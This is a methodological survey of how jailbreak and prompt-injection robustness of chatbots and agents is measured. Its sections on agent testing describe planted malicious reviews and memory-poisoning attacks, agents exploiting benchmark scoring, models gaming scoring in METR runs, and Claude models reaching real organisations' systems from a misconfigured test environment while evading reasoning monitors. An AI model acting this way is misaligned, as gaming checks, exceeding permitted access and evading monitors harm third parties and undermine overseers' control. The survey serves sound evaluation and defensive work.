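*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the precision-corrected figure as a conservative lower bound, which is right only if the precision comes from the same mix of replies as the ASR. The judge's precision is 75% on B's replies, half of which are harmful. If only 5% of B's replies were harmful, the same TPR and FPR would give an ASR of 33% and a precision of 14%. Reusing the 75% precision would then give a corrected rate of 25%, five times the true rate.

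Lee and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR for this reason. Both can stay the same when the share of harmful replies changes, as long as the judge scores harmful and harmless replies as it did before. A new attack or target may also change how the judge scores them, so an evaluator has to measure both rates separately for each attack and target.

Precision correction is still useful for finding out how many reported breaks are real. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), one combination of attack and target had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.7% based on the judge's labels. The judge had flagged only 65 replies, so people could label all of them, and the corrected ASR was 11.7%.

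### How many labels a correction needs

An evaluator never knows the TPR and FPR exactly, and the uncertainty in them carries over to α. Suppose the judge scores n replies, and people label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies to measure its error rates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected rate is

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

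The denominator is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so it magnifies every source of error. For chatbot B, with 1,000 judged replies and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% margins are:

| Method | Estimate for chatbot B |
| --- | --- |
| Raw ASR | 60% ± 3 points |
| Corrected, if the TPR and FPR were known exactly | 50% ± 5 |
| Corrected, with the TPR and FPR estimated from 200 labels | 50% ± 10 |
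| The same, with unlimited judged replies | 50% ± 9 |
| 200 random replies labelled by people, without a judge | 50% ± 7 |

The raw ASR has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates and sample sizes 10,000 times. Their corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

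In the last row of the table, the evaluator would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge and using the 200 human labels directly. When the true rate is 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of reply has to be right at least 85% of the time to help, and more often at other rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

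When α is small, nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from the FPR, so it makes sense to label mostly harmless replies when evaluating a robust target.

A developer may only need to show that α is below some limit, say 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into the ASR that the judge would report if α were exactly 5%, which is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·0.05. With B's error rates, this is 33%. To pass, the target's ASR has to be far enough below 33% that neither chance nor errors in the estimated TPR and FPR could plausibly explain the gap. With 10,000 judged replies and 100 labels of each kind, the pass mark is about 26%. But a chatbot that never fails would still have an ASR of about 30% because of false positives, and would pass only about one time in six.

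If the developer knew the TPR and FPR exactly, the pass mark would be 32% and the safe chatbot would nearly always pass. Feng and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for all the practical methods they compared. Without the judge, 59 randomly chosen replies would be enough if people found none of them harmful, by the same arithmetic as for planted flaws.

### One attempt or 392

So far each request has had one reply. But many studies count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, which changes α itself. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

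P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Attempts (K) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack called generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the chatbot selects words. For each request, they generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The ASR on Llama 2 13B was 89%, compared with 31% for the rival attack, GCG, which got only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to the drug trial with different survival periods. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the suffixes it produces at each step of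 its search.

Putting the one-attempt ASR into the formula as p can give the wrong result, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. A chatbot that always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest has an ASR of 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. A chatbot that complies with every request 20% of the time also has a one-attempt ASR of 20%, but after 49 attempts at each request its ASR is almost 100%.

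Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference within a single model. They asked Llama 2 13B each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at every setting. One setting, *temperature*, controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the 49-attempt ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 attempts.

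Predicting the ASR after many attempts from the results of a few therefore requires estimating how p varies between requests. SABER, a method described by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), fits a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities) to the results of about 100 attempts and uses it to predict the ASR after 1,000.

### Asking again as a baseline

An attack that needs 50 attempts should at least succeed more often than sending the plain request 50 times. Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 attempts for each of 17 jailbreaks but only one for the plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the attack success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

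This is a good reason to doubt that most of those jailbreaks do much on Llama 2, but it isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high and can produce garbled text, which judges may score incorrectly, and some of the 160 requests were harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program they used. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, the ASR was 0% with all three of their judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% with the phrase matcher, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model judge. One researcher read the replies informally and estimated the ASR at about 42%.

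The smaller number of attempts could explain the drop from 50% to 0%. If every request had the same probability p of success per attempt, an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% over 100 attempts would mean a p of about 0.7%. A test with one attempt at each of 50 requests would then find no successes about 70% of the time. A single round of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will withstand repeated attempts.

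The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In their first test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues allowed the DeepInception attack one reply per request and allowed a second attack, which rewrites the request, up to 25 replies. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change. Reporting the success rate for several different numbers of attempts would show readers where the ranking of two attacks changes.

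### A judge with 392 chances to be wrong

The table above also applies if p is the judge's false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a chatbot never produces a harmful reply and the judge has an FPR of 1%. After 50 attempts per request, the judge has flagged at least one harmless reply for 39% of the requests. After 392 attempts, that share rises to 98%, so the chatbot gets an ASR of 98% even though all its replies were harmless.

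This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the chatbot answers every attempt with nearly the same refusal, the judge will probably give nearly the same verdict each time and falsely flag far fewer requests. Attacks that vary their wording or push the chatbot into incoherent text give the judge more separate chances to be wrong.

To keep the chance of at least one false break below 5% over 392 independent attempts, a judge would need an FPR of about 0.013%, or one error in 7,600 harmless replies. Showing that a judge is this accurate would require it to score roughly 23,000 labelled harmless replies without an error. It is much easier to have people read the replies that the judge flagged.

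Correcting the final score with error rates measured on single replies doesn't work either. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, an ASR of 98% after 392 attempts would be "corrected" to 109%. The formula is valid for repeated attempts only if the TPR and FPR also refer to whole requests. The TPR is then how often the full procedure reports a break when at least one of the 392 replies is harmful, and the FPR is how often it reports one when none is. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend validating the complete procedure, including how it selects replies.

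Precision correction can also be applied to repeated attempts. If the judge flagged m replies to a request and each flag is right with probability q, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At 50% precision, five flags give a 97% chance that at least one is right. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* applied this kind of correction and found that repeated sampling still clearly beat single attempts, because most requests where the attack succeeded had several harmful replies. Repeated attempts therefore do find real failures, and many flags on one request are much stronger evidence of a real failure than a single flag.

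This correction also assumes independent errors. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* points out that the corrected rate is too low on average when q is an estimate. For example, if the true q is 50% but samples estimate it as 30% or 70% equally often, the corrected rate for five flags averages 91% instead of 97%.

### Running the same test again

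Two runs with the same attack, target and judge can give different ASRs. To measure how much they differ, Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the judge Llama Guard 3. They repeated each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

Judges can also be random, and at a judge temperature above zero, the same reply may get a different verdict each time. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations they tested. For the attack PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. At a judge temperature of zero, the extra verdicts changed nothing. The most extreme result was for Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the forbidden request over several turns. With ten verdicts required, its ASR was 86%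 at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of one.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR, but their results don't establish this. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten removes real successes as well as false ones. If a judge has a 90% chance of recognising a harmful reply on each try, it will give ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. And a judge that always mistakes a certain kind of harmless reply for a harmful one will flag it all ten times. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes the score repeatable but doesn't make it correct. Only human labels can show whether the single-verdict or ten-verdict ASR is closer to the truth.

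The size of the study is also unclear. The main text mentions a set of 10 prompts, but the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts. The ASRs quoted above are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 10 prompts and five seeds. In that case, the margin on an ASR near 50% is about 14 points, not 1.4, and the differences of up to 20 points between most seeds could easily be due to chance.

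Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a target model's answers repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5% of the time.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports 400 break-in attempts on one computer system, which give a better idea of how many runs a test needs. Full success ranged from 25 of 100 runs for a Qwen model to 85 for Gemini Flash-Lite, with 56 for GPT-4o-mini and 61 for Claude. With 100 runs, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Earlier studies of this kind typically used one to ten runs per model, and even six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

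The overloaded service cut short Claude's other 39 runs, and an early draft of the study counted the service's error messages as refusals by Claude. The comparison is also flawed because Claude accidentally ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3.

More attempts at each request can't replace more requests. A test with 50 requests and 100 attempts at each produces 5,000 replies but covers only 50 requests, and another list of 50 might give a different ASR. The margin of error for a claim about harmful requests in general depends mainly on the number of requests.

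### Which test items carry information

If an evaluator can afford only a few requests, some are much more useful than others. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how useful each question is from the answers of many test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to up to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The probability that a model gives the safe answer to an item is

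P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, which is how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a²·P(1 − P).

An item with discrimination a = 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that passes it half the time, but only about 0.08 units about a model that passes it 98% of the time. An item with a = 1 never provides more than 0.25 units. The most informative items therefore have high discrimination and outcomes that are hard to predict.

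*Adaptive testing* uses this by choosing each item according to the model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way were enough to recover a model's score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. With so few replies per model, people could label them all instead of using the judge, and probably should, because one wrong verdict affects the score much more among ten items than among 500.

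Estimating a and b requires results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items in the AdvBench benchmark. In the other half, these items had only 28% of the discrimination estimated from the first. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. An evaluator with results from ten models couldn't expect to identify the best items reliably.

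The study removed items that every model passed, since they don't help show which model is safer. This is risky for robustness testing because a new model might be the first to fail one of them. Likewise, a planted flaw that every attack finds is useless for ranking attacks, but it can still reveal that a new attack is broken.

Judge errors can also shape what the items seem to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues grouped the eight benchmarks by how strongly models' abilities on them were related, and interpreted the three groups as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. But each group also had a different type of judge. Language models scored the four benchmarks in the first group, smaller scoring models scored the two in the second, and text matching scored the two in the third. A model whose refusals use unusual phrases would do badly on both text-matched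 benchmarks, whatever their subject, so the third group may partly reflect the scoring method instead of how the models behave. Scoring the same replies with a second type of judge would test this.

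## Checking the test environment for AI agents

Testing an AI agent requires working inboxes, files, web pages and user accounts, in addition to the request, reply and judge needed to test a chatbot. A fault in any part of this environment can change the result without producing an error message.

### What has to work before an agent can resist

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to read product reviews and summarise the customer's recent orders. An attacker has posted a review instructing the assistant to email the order details to a stranger. If no email turns up, the assistant may have ignored the instruction. But the shop may also have failed to publish the review, the assistant may never have opened it, the mail server may have been down, or the email may have gone to an inbox that nobody checked.

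The test records a violation only if five things happen in order, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is a product:

ASR = P(delivered) × P(read) × P(obeyed) × P(action works) × P(recorded).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Only P(obeyed) describes the agent's resistance. If an agent obeys half of the malicious instructions it reads, and the other four probabilities are 90%, 80%, 90% and 95%, its ASR is 31% instead of 50%, although no single part of the environment looks badly broken.

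The environment also has to return to the same starting state before every run. If an email from the first run is still in the outbox during the second, the oracle may count it again. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, it may be more cautious because it has a record of the earlier attack, or it may follow a malicious instruction stored during an earlier run. A failed reset can therefore raise or lower the ASR.

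### Timeouts and delivery failures

A run in which the attack never arrived is missing data, and so is one that stopped before the agent finished. Take an invented test of 200 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Verified violation | 12 |
| Attack read, run completed, no violation | 128 |
| Attack not delivered | 40 |
| Timeout with no violation so far | 20 |

An evaluator who counts the last two rows as resistance gets an ASR of 12/200, or 6%. Excluding those 60 runs gives 12/140, or 8.6%. If all 60 would have ended in a violation, the rate would be 72/200, or 36%. The evaluator should report the 8.6% together with the number of failed runs, because 8.6% is a fair estimate only if the failed runs would have gone like the others.

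For timeouts, that assumption is doubtful. Some failures happen late, so a time limit can end a run before they occur. In one of the GreyZone case studies described below, the agent leaked nothing until the last of five permitted messages. If the run had stopped after four, the agent would have appeared to resist. The evaluator should also run the oracle on interrupted runs, because the agent may have broken the rules before the timeout, and that violation still counts.

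### How GreyZone defines and checks a violation

GreyZone, the benchmark for red-teaming services, has to separate a weak attack from a broken environment. Zhou and colleagues define each of its 46 scenarios as

σ = ⟨A, s₀, P, g, C, O⟩.

A is one of the ten applications, including its agent and tools, and s₀ is the initial state. P is the security policy, g is the particular violation the attacker wants, C lists what the attacker may do, and O is the oracle. Every service gets the same goal and limits but chooses its own attack.

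The shopping assistant above comes from one of these scenarios. The attacker plays a third-party seller who can post a review but can't read customers' orders. The oracle then searches outgoing email for real customer data. Neither the agent nor the attacker can use the oracle's access to the application's records. GreyZone stores the red-teaming service's verdict separately, so an evaluator can see where it differs from the oracle's.

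Many oracles compare the system's state before and after a run, so it matters when they record the starting state. In a banking scenario, the attacker's preparation creates transactions. GreyZone records the starting state after this preparation, so that the oracle doesn't attribute these transactions to the agent. In another scenario, the task doesn't authorise refunds, and the oracle counts only payments whose status changed to refunded during the task.

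GreyZone also helps the attacker deliver malicious content. In the shopping scenario, the test program publishes the seller's review before the assistant starts work. The result therefore measures what happens once a malicious review is visible, not how often a real shop would let one through. GreyZone also simulates some outside services, such as Gmail and a stock-trading account. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations may lack restrictions found in real systems. For example, a real mail provider might block a malicious email as spam, while the Gmail emulator delivers it.

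Each service connects to the scenarios through an adapter, a small program that translates the service's messages. GreyZone has adapters for Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam. A faulty adapter would make a good service look weak, so a tester should first send a harmless marked message through each adapter and confirm that it reaches the agent unchanged.

### Two case studies with one service

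Zhou and colleagues have so far published two case studies, both with Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo tried to make a coding agent reveal a secret access key. It used all ten permitted messages, and neither the oracle nor a check of the ten replies found the key. In the second, it tried to get a confidential memo through an office assistant that could contact a private agent. The assistant refused at first but eventually disclosed all three protected facts, and the oracle confirmed the leak by checking the messages and the group's files.

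These are single runs with different agent models and numbers of messages, so they don't show how Promptfoo ranks against the other three services or whether the coding agent is safer than the office assistant.

The first result is still more informative than a bare "no violation". The records show that the agent could use the key and post replies that the attacker could read, so the forbidden disclosure was probably possible. But the oracle searches only for the key itself, so it didn't count the agent revealing the key's length and the start of its hash, a kind of fingerprint.

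Searching for exact values rarely produces false alarms, but it can miss a leak that is worded differently. If a memo gives a deadline of 14 March and the agent tells the attacker "two weeks after the end of February", a search for "14 March" misses the leak. Human labels can expose such misses, as they do for judges.

### Control runs for one scenario

A tester can check an environment by running agents in it whose behaviour is known in advance, such as short scripts with no language model. For the shopping scenario, the environment should report whether the assistant opened the malicious review, whether it completed the customer's task, and whether it emailed customer data to the seller.

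| Control run | Expected reading | Wrong reading | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched initial state, with no attack and no agent | No violation | Violation | The success condition already holds, or data from an earlier run remains |
| Agent that does nothing, with the review in place | Review not opened, task not done, no violation | Resisted | The report counts unread attacks as resistance |
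| Same | Same | Violation | Planting the attack is enough to trigger the oracle |
| Same | Same | Task done | The task check accepts empty work |
| Agent scripted to email the orders to the seller | Violation | No violation | Email doesn't work, or the oracle checks the wrong place |
| Agent scripted to refuse: it opens the review, gives the customer the summary and emails nobody | Review opened, task done, no violation | Violation | The oracle mistakes the permitted summary for a leak, or the reset failed |
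| Same | Same | Review not opened | The shop never published the review, or the log doesn't record page views |

If the tester runs the violating script first, resets the environment and then runs the refusing script, the last run also tests the reset. A tester who starts with the refusing script would miss a reset that leaves old emails behind.

The violating script can produce no violation even when nothing is faulty, for example because the application blocks emails to unknown addresses. The complete system is then robust to this attack, but the scenario can't measure whether the language model inside it would have obeyed. The result therefore doesn't show that the same model would be robust in an application without the block.

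One violating script tests only one way of breaking the rule. The tester can write several, such as one that puts the orders in an attachment and another that splits them between two emails. These scripts are known violations, like flaws planted to test an attack, so the share that the oracle catches estimates its true positive rate for these kinds of leak.

The agent that does nothing has exposed a serious fault in a published benchmark. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent that returned an empty reply passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent running on GPT-4o. Some requests were impossible, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, so doing nothing left the records in the correct state. In a robustness test, doing nothing is always safe, so an attack success rate needs to be reported with the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

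The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), covers several of the same faults. The version published by UIUC Kang Lab includes checks on whether the environment clears all data between runs, whether the necessary tools stay available, and whether the evaluation handles losing access to a tool. Daniel Kang, who helped develop the checklist, reports the results for ten agent benchmarks in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had scoring that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

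### AutoRedClaw's checks

Writing scripts for every scenario takes time, and a program that generates hundreds of test cases needs automatic checks. *AutoRedClaw* generates attacks on personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files. Its *inject* cases test whether outside content can make the agent save a malicious instruction in one of these files. Its *trigger* cases start with the instruction already saved and test whether the agent acts on it.

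Each case has to pass four checks:

1. *Oracle completeness.* The case must define an observable success condition that the software can check. If the attack is supposed to change the agent's memory, the case has to name the file and the text that should appear in it.
2. *Reachability.* A case fails if, for example, the user's task is to visit a web page but the malicious text is in an unrelated local file. Trigger cases pass automatically, because the agent loads the poisoned file when it starts.
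3. *Initial state.* A case fails if, for example, the attacker wants a file deleted that never existed, because every agent would appear to have obeyed.
4. *Feasibility.* A real agent attempts the case, and the case qualifies if the attack succeeds.

Unlike a scripted violation, the feasibility check provides evidence that the attack can influence a real model. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases had succeeded. The rest include impossible cases and cases that the trial agent resisted, which this check can't distinguish.

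Selecting cases in this way also raises the ASR. *AutoRedClaw* ran its trials with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and memory, and then built a benchmark of 330 cases from the successful trials. On that benchmark, DeepSeek in OpenClaw had an ASR of 81.3% for inject cases and 90.7% for trigger cases. Three other models in the same program had ASRs between 45% and 72%. Those models may be more robust, but the comparison also favors them because the cases were chosen for succeeding against DeepSeek. None of these figures estimates how often a typical attack works.

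DeepSeek's own results show that one failed run proves little. In total, 28 of 150 inject attacks and 14 of 150 trigger attacks failed on the same model and program used in the trials. If the environment was the same both times, chance alone determined whether those attacks worked.

The benchmark also measures how often agents complete the user's task, which helps interpret a low ASR. SeClaw, an assistant designed for security, had an average ASR of 13.0% on inject cases and completed 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 65.7% and 78.5% for OpenClaw. Some of SeClaw's apparent resistance could come from runs in which it gave up before reaching the malicious text. This probably isn't the main explanation, because its ASR was also low (10.5%) on trigger cases, where the agent loads the text at the start. A log of the pages and files the agent opened would show how often this happened.

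### Benchmarks that reward an agent for nothing

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known agent benchmarks with an agent that tried to get a high score without doing the tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or very close to it on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of computer use).

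The same team then extended the audit to ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They report 219 separate flaws and near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, again achieved without solving a task. OSWorld was now among the nine, so the 73% from April had probably understated how easy it was to game. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Control runs on a few tasks would probably expose the flaws that affect every task but would miss most of those that affect only one.

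These benchmarks test capability. The audit shows that an agent can get an undeserved score on them, but not that published scores are wrong. However, models do sometimes exploit such flaws. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation METR, which saw two models game the scoring in more than 30% of its runs.

The incentives are different in a robustness test, where the red-teaming service gets credit when the oracle reports a violation. A service that searches automatically for high scores may find a way to trigger the oracle without making the agent do anything wrong. The target agent could also damage the evidence, deliberately or by accident, if it can write to the records that the oracle reads. In both kinds of test, the scoring program therefore needs records that the system under test can't change. GreyZone's separate access for the oracle serves this purpose.

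Wang and colleagues also tested whether the flaws were easy to fix. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and the original exploits then scored close to zero. But when the auditing program searched again, it found new exploits, and only four repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. A tester who reran only the old exploits would have wrongly concluded that nearly all the benchmarks were fixed. The failed repairs were mostly on benchmarks whose basic design was risky, such as those that ran the agent and the scoring program in the same process.

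On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of repairs and new searches reduced the share to below 10%. For OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing, it fell to zero, meaning that the auditing program found nothing more. The auditing program and the repairs both ran on the same coding agent, Claude Code, so both could have missed a flaw that it tends to overlook.

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of its seven groups of questions covers trial attacks on the scoring before release, much like the control runs above.

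### A test environment connected to the real internet

An environment can also fail by letting an agent act outside it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

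In these capability tests, Claude had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on July 29 that a misconfigured environment had also let OpenAI's models reach the internet.

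Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, whose fictional company turned out to share its name with a real web domain. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The accounts may be compatible, since Irregular mainly discusses the incident with the shared name, but checking only that scenario would not have been enough.

Such faults are hard to find by watching ordinary runs. Irregular estimates that incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 1,000 trial runs would have less than a 10% chance of producing one. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the environment tests for the fault directly and doesn't depend on what a model does.

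Reviewing the records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic reported in September that its first review had overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence about unknown ones. By the arithmetic for planted flaws, four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the scan.

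Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the incident involving the model Claude Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A log of outgoing connections avoids this problem because it records connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

The faulty environment doesn't fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. So a run in a broken environment can reveal a real model failure even when it is useless for measuring what the evaluator intended.

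In two of the three July incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to a real one. An unreachable target in a capability test makes the model look less capable than it is, and an agent that can't carry out the forbidden action in a robustness test looks safer than it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle and to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

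An open connection can also cause the oracle to miss a violation. If the shopping assistant sends a customer's orders to a real address while the oracle searches only the simulated mailboxes, the test will record that the assistant resisted. Two more control runs would detect these faults. In one, a script tries to contact the intended target, which should succeed. In the other, a script tries to contact a harmless outside address owned by the tester, which should fail.

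## Independent checks, standards and repeat validation

A team that runs every test described so far on its own tools may still never find a mistake that comes from misunderstanding its threat model or using the same faulty library everywhere. Laboratories that measure physical quantities therefore also check their results against outside references and other laboratories. Much of their approach would work for AI, but it depends on an agreed reference, which robustness testing lacks.

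### How measurement laboratories earn trust

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines the terms of measurement science.

Before a laboratory weighs samples of a medicine, it *calibrates* its scale by weighing a reference weight. If a 100 g weight reads 100.03 g, the scale reads 0.03 g too high at that point, and the laboratory can correct for it. The reference weight is only useful if somebody has compared it with a better one, and so on through a documented chain that ends at the definition of the kilogram. A result with such a chain behind it has *traceability*. Each link adds to the *measurement uncertainty*, which is how far the true mass could plausibly be from the reported one.

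Calibrating the scale won't reveal that a technician lets the samples get damp. For this reason, laboratories also measure the same object separately and compare results, which ISO/IEC 17025 tells them to do where they can. If two laboratories report x₁ and x₂ with 95% margins U₁ and U₂, a common measure of their disagreement is

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²).

If E is above 1, the stated uncertainties probably don't explain the gap. For example, suppose two teams test the same chatbot and report attack success rates (ASRs) of 12% ± 3 points and 20% ± 4 points. E is 8/5, or 1.6, so at least one team has probably overlooked a source of error. If both teams used the same list of requests, their results should have been even closer, because they share any error from the choice of requests.

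### The missing reference

| In a laboratory | Closest equivalent in robustness testing | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Running an attack on planted flaws, or a verifier on problems with known answers | Evidence that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones |
| Traceability | A record of every version and setting | A shared reference at the end of the chain |
| Measurement uncertainty | An interval that covers sampling and judge errors | An estimate of the failures that no attack has found |
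| Comparison between laboratories | Several teams testing the same frozen target | Teams whose attacks and judges don't share weaknesses |

The shared reference is the hardest of these to supply. A reference chatbot would need a true ASR that everyone accepts, but its ASR depends on the threat model and on attacks that nobody has invented yet. A public reference chatbot would also become less useful as developers tuned their attacks to it, unlike a reference weight, which keeps its mass however many laboratories use it. In a draft plan for its measurement research, NIST doubts that anyone can develop a single meaningful method for measuring all of AI.

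Several narrow references are more realistic. One could be a frozen model with every break that people have confirmed on it. The confirmed breaks would give a minimum for the model's true ASR, and an attack that missed many of them would be too weak.

In July 2026 NIST started a program that could help with the tuning problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST will test models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring, starting with models that handle both text and images. NIST intends to expand the program to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subjects. The program tests only models, so to validate attack tools, NIST would have to hide flaws in a set of targets and let tool developers search for them.

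Methods for estimating uncertainty are easier to carry over, although Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. NIST's AI 800-3 (2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from random variation between repeated answers. NIST tried this method on results from 22 language models and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The resulting interval still doesn't account for types of weakness that the attack never finds.

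Metrologists list every source of doubt in an *uncertainty budget*. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) attempts something similar for agent benchmarks by multiplying the shares of valid signal that the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring each retain. If these are 70%, 80% and 75%, at most 42% of the signal remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it doesn't account for errors that cancel out. It is most useful for showing which measurements are missing, such as the scoring figure, which was unavailable for all five benchmark setups Caban examined.

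### When two teams test the same model

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that minor differences in method could affect the results. Later joint exercises covered other languages and AI agents. According to NIST (2026), members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated evaluations.

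The test setup alone can change a score substantially. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the same models across different software and providers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, switching the software that gives the model its tools changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Caban cites a study of a customer-service benchmark in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. These are capability scores, but robustness tests of agents use the same kinds of software and simulated people.

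Test results can also depend on which company runs the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network's guide for outside evaluators, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider might store the model's numbers with less precision, accept shorter inputs or format conversations incorrectly. In a robustness test, these problems could make a chatbot look safer because it can't follow a complicated attack, or less safe because it loses the instructions that tell it to refuse.

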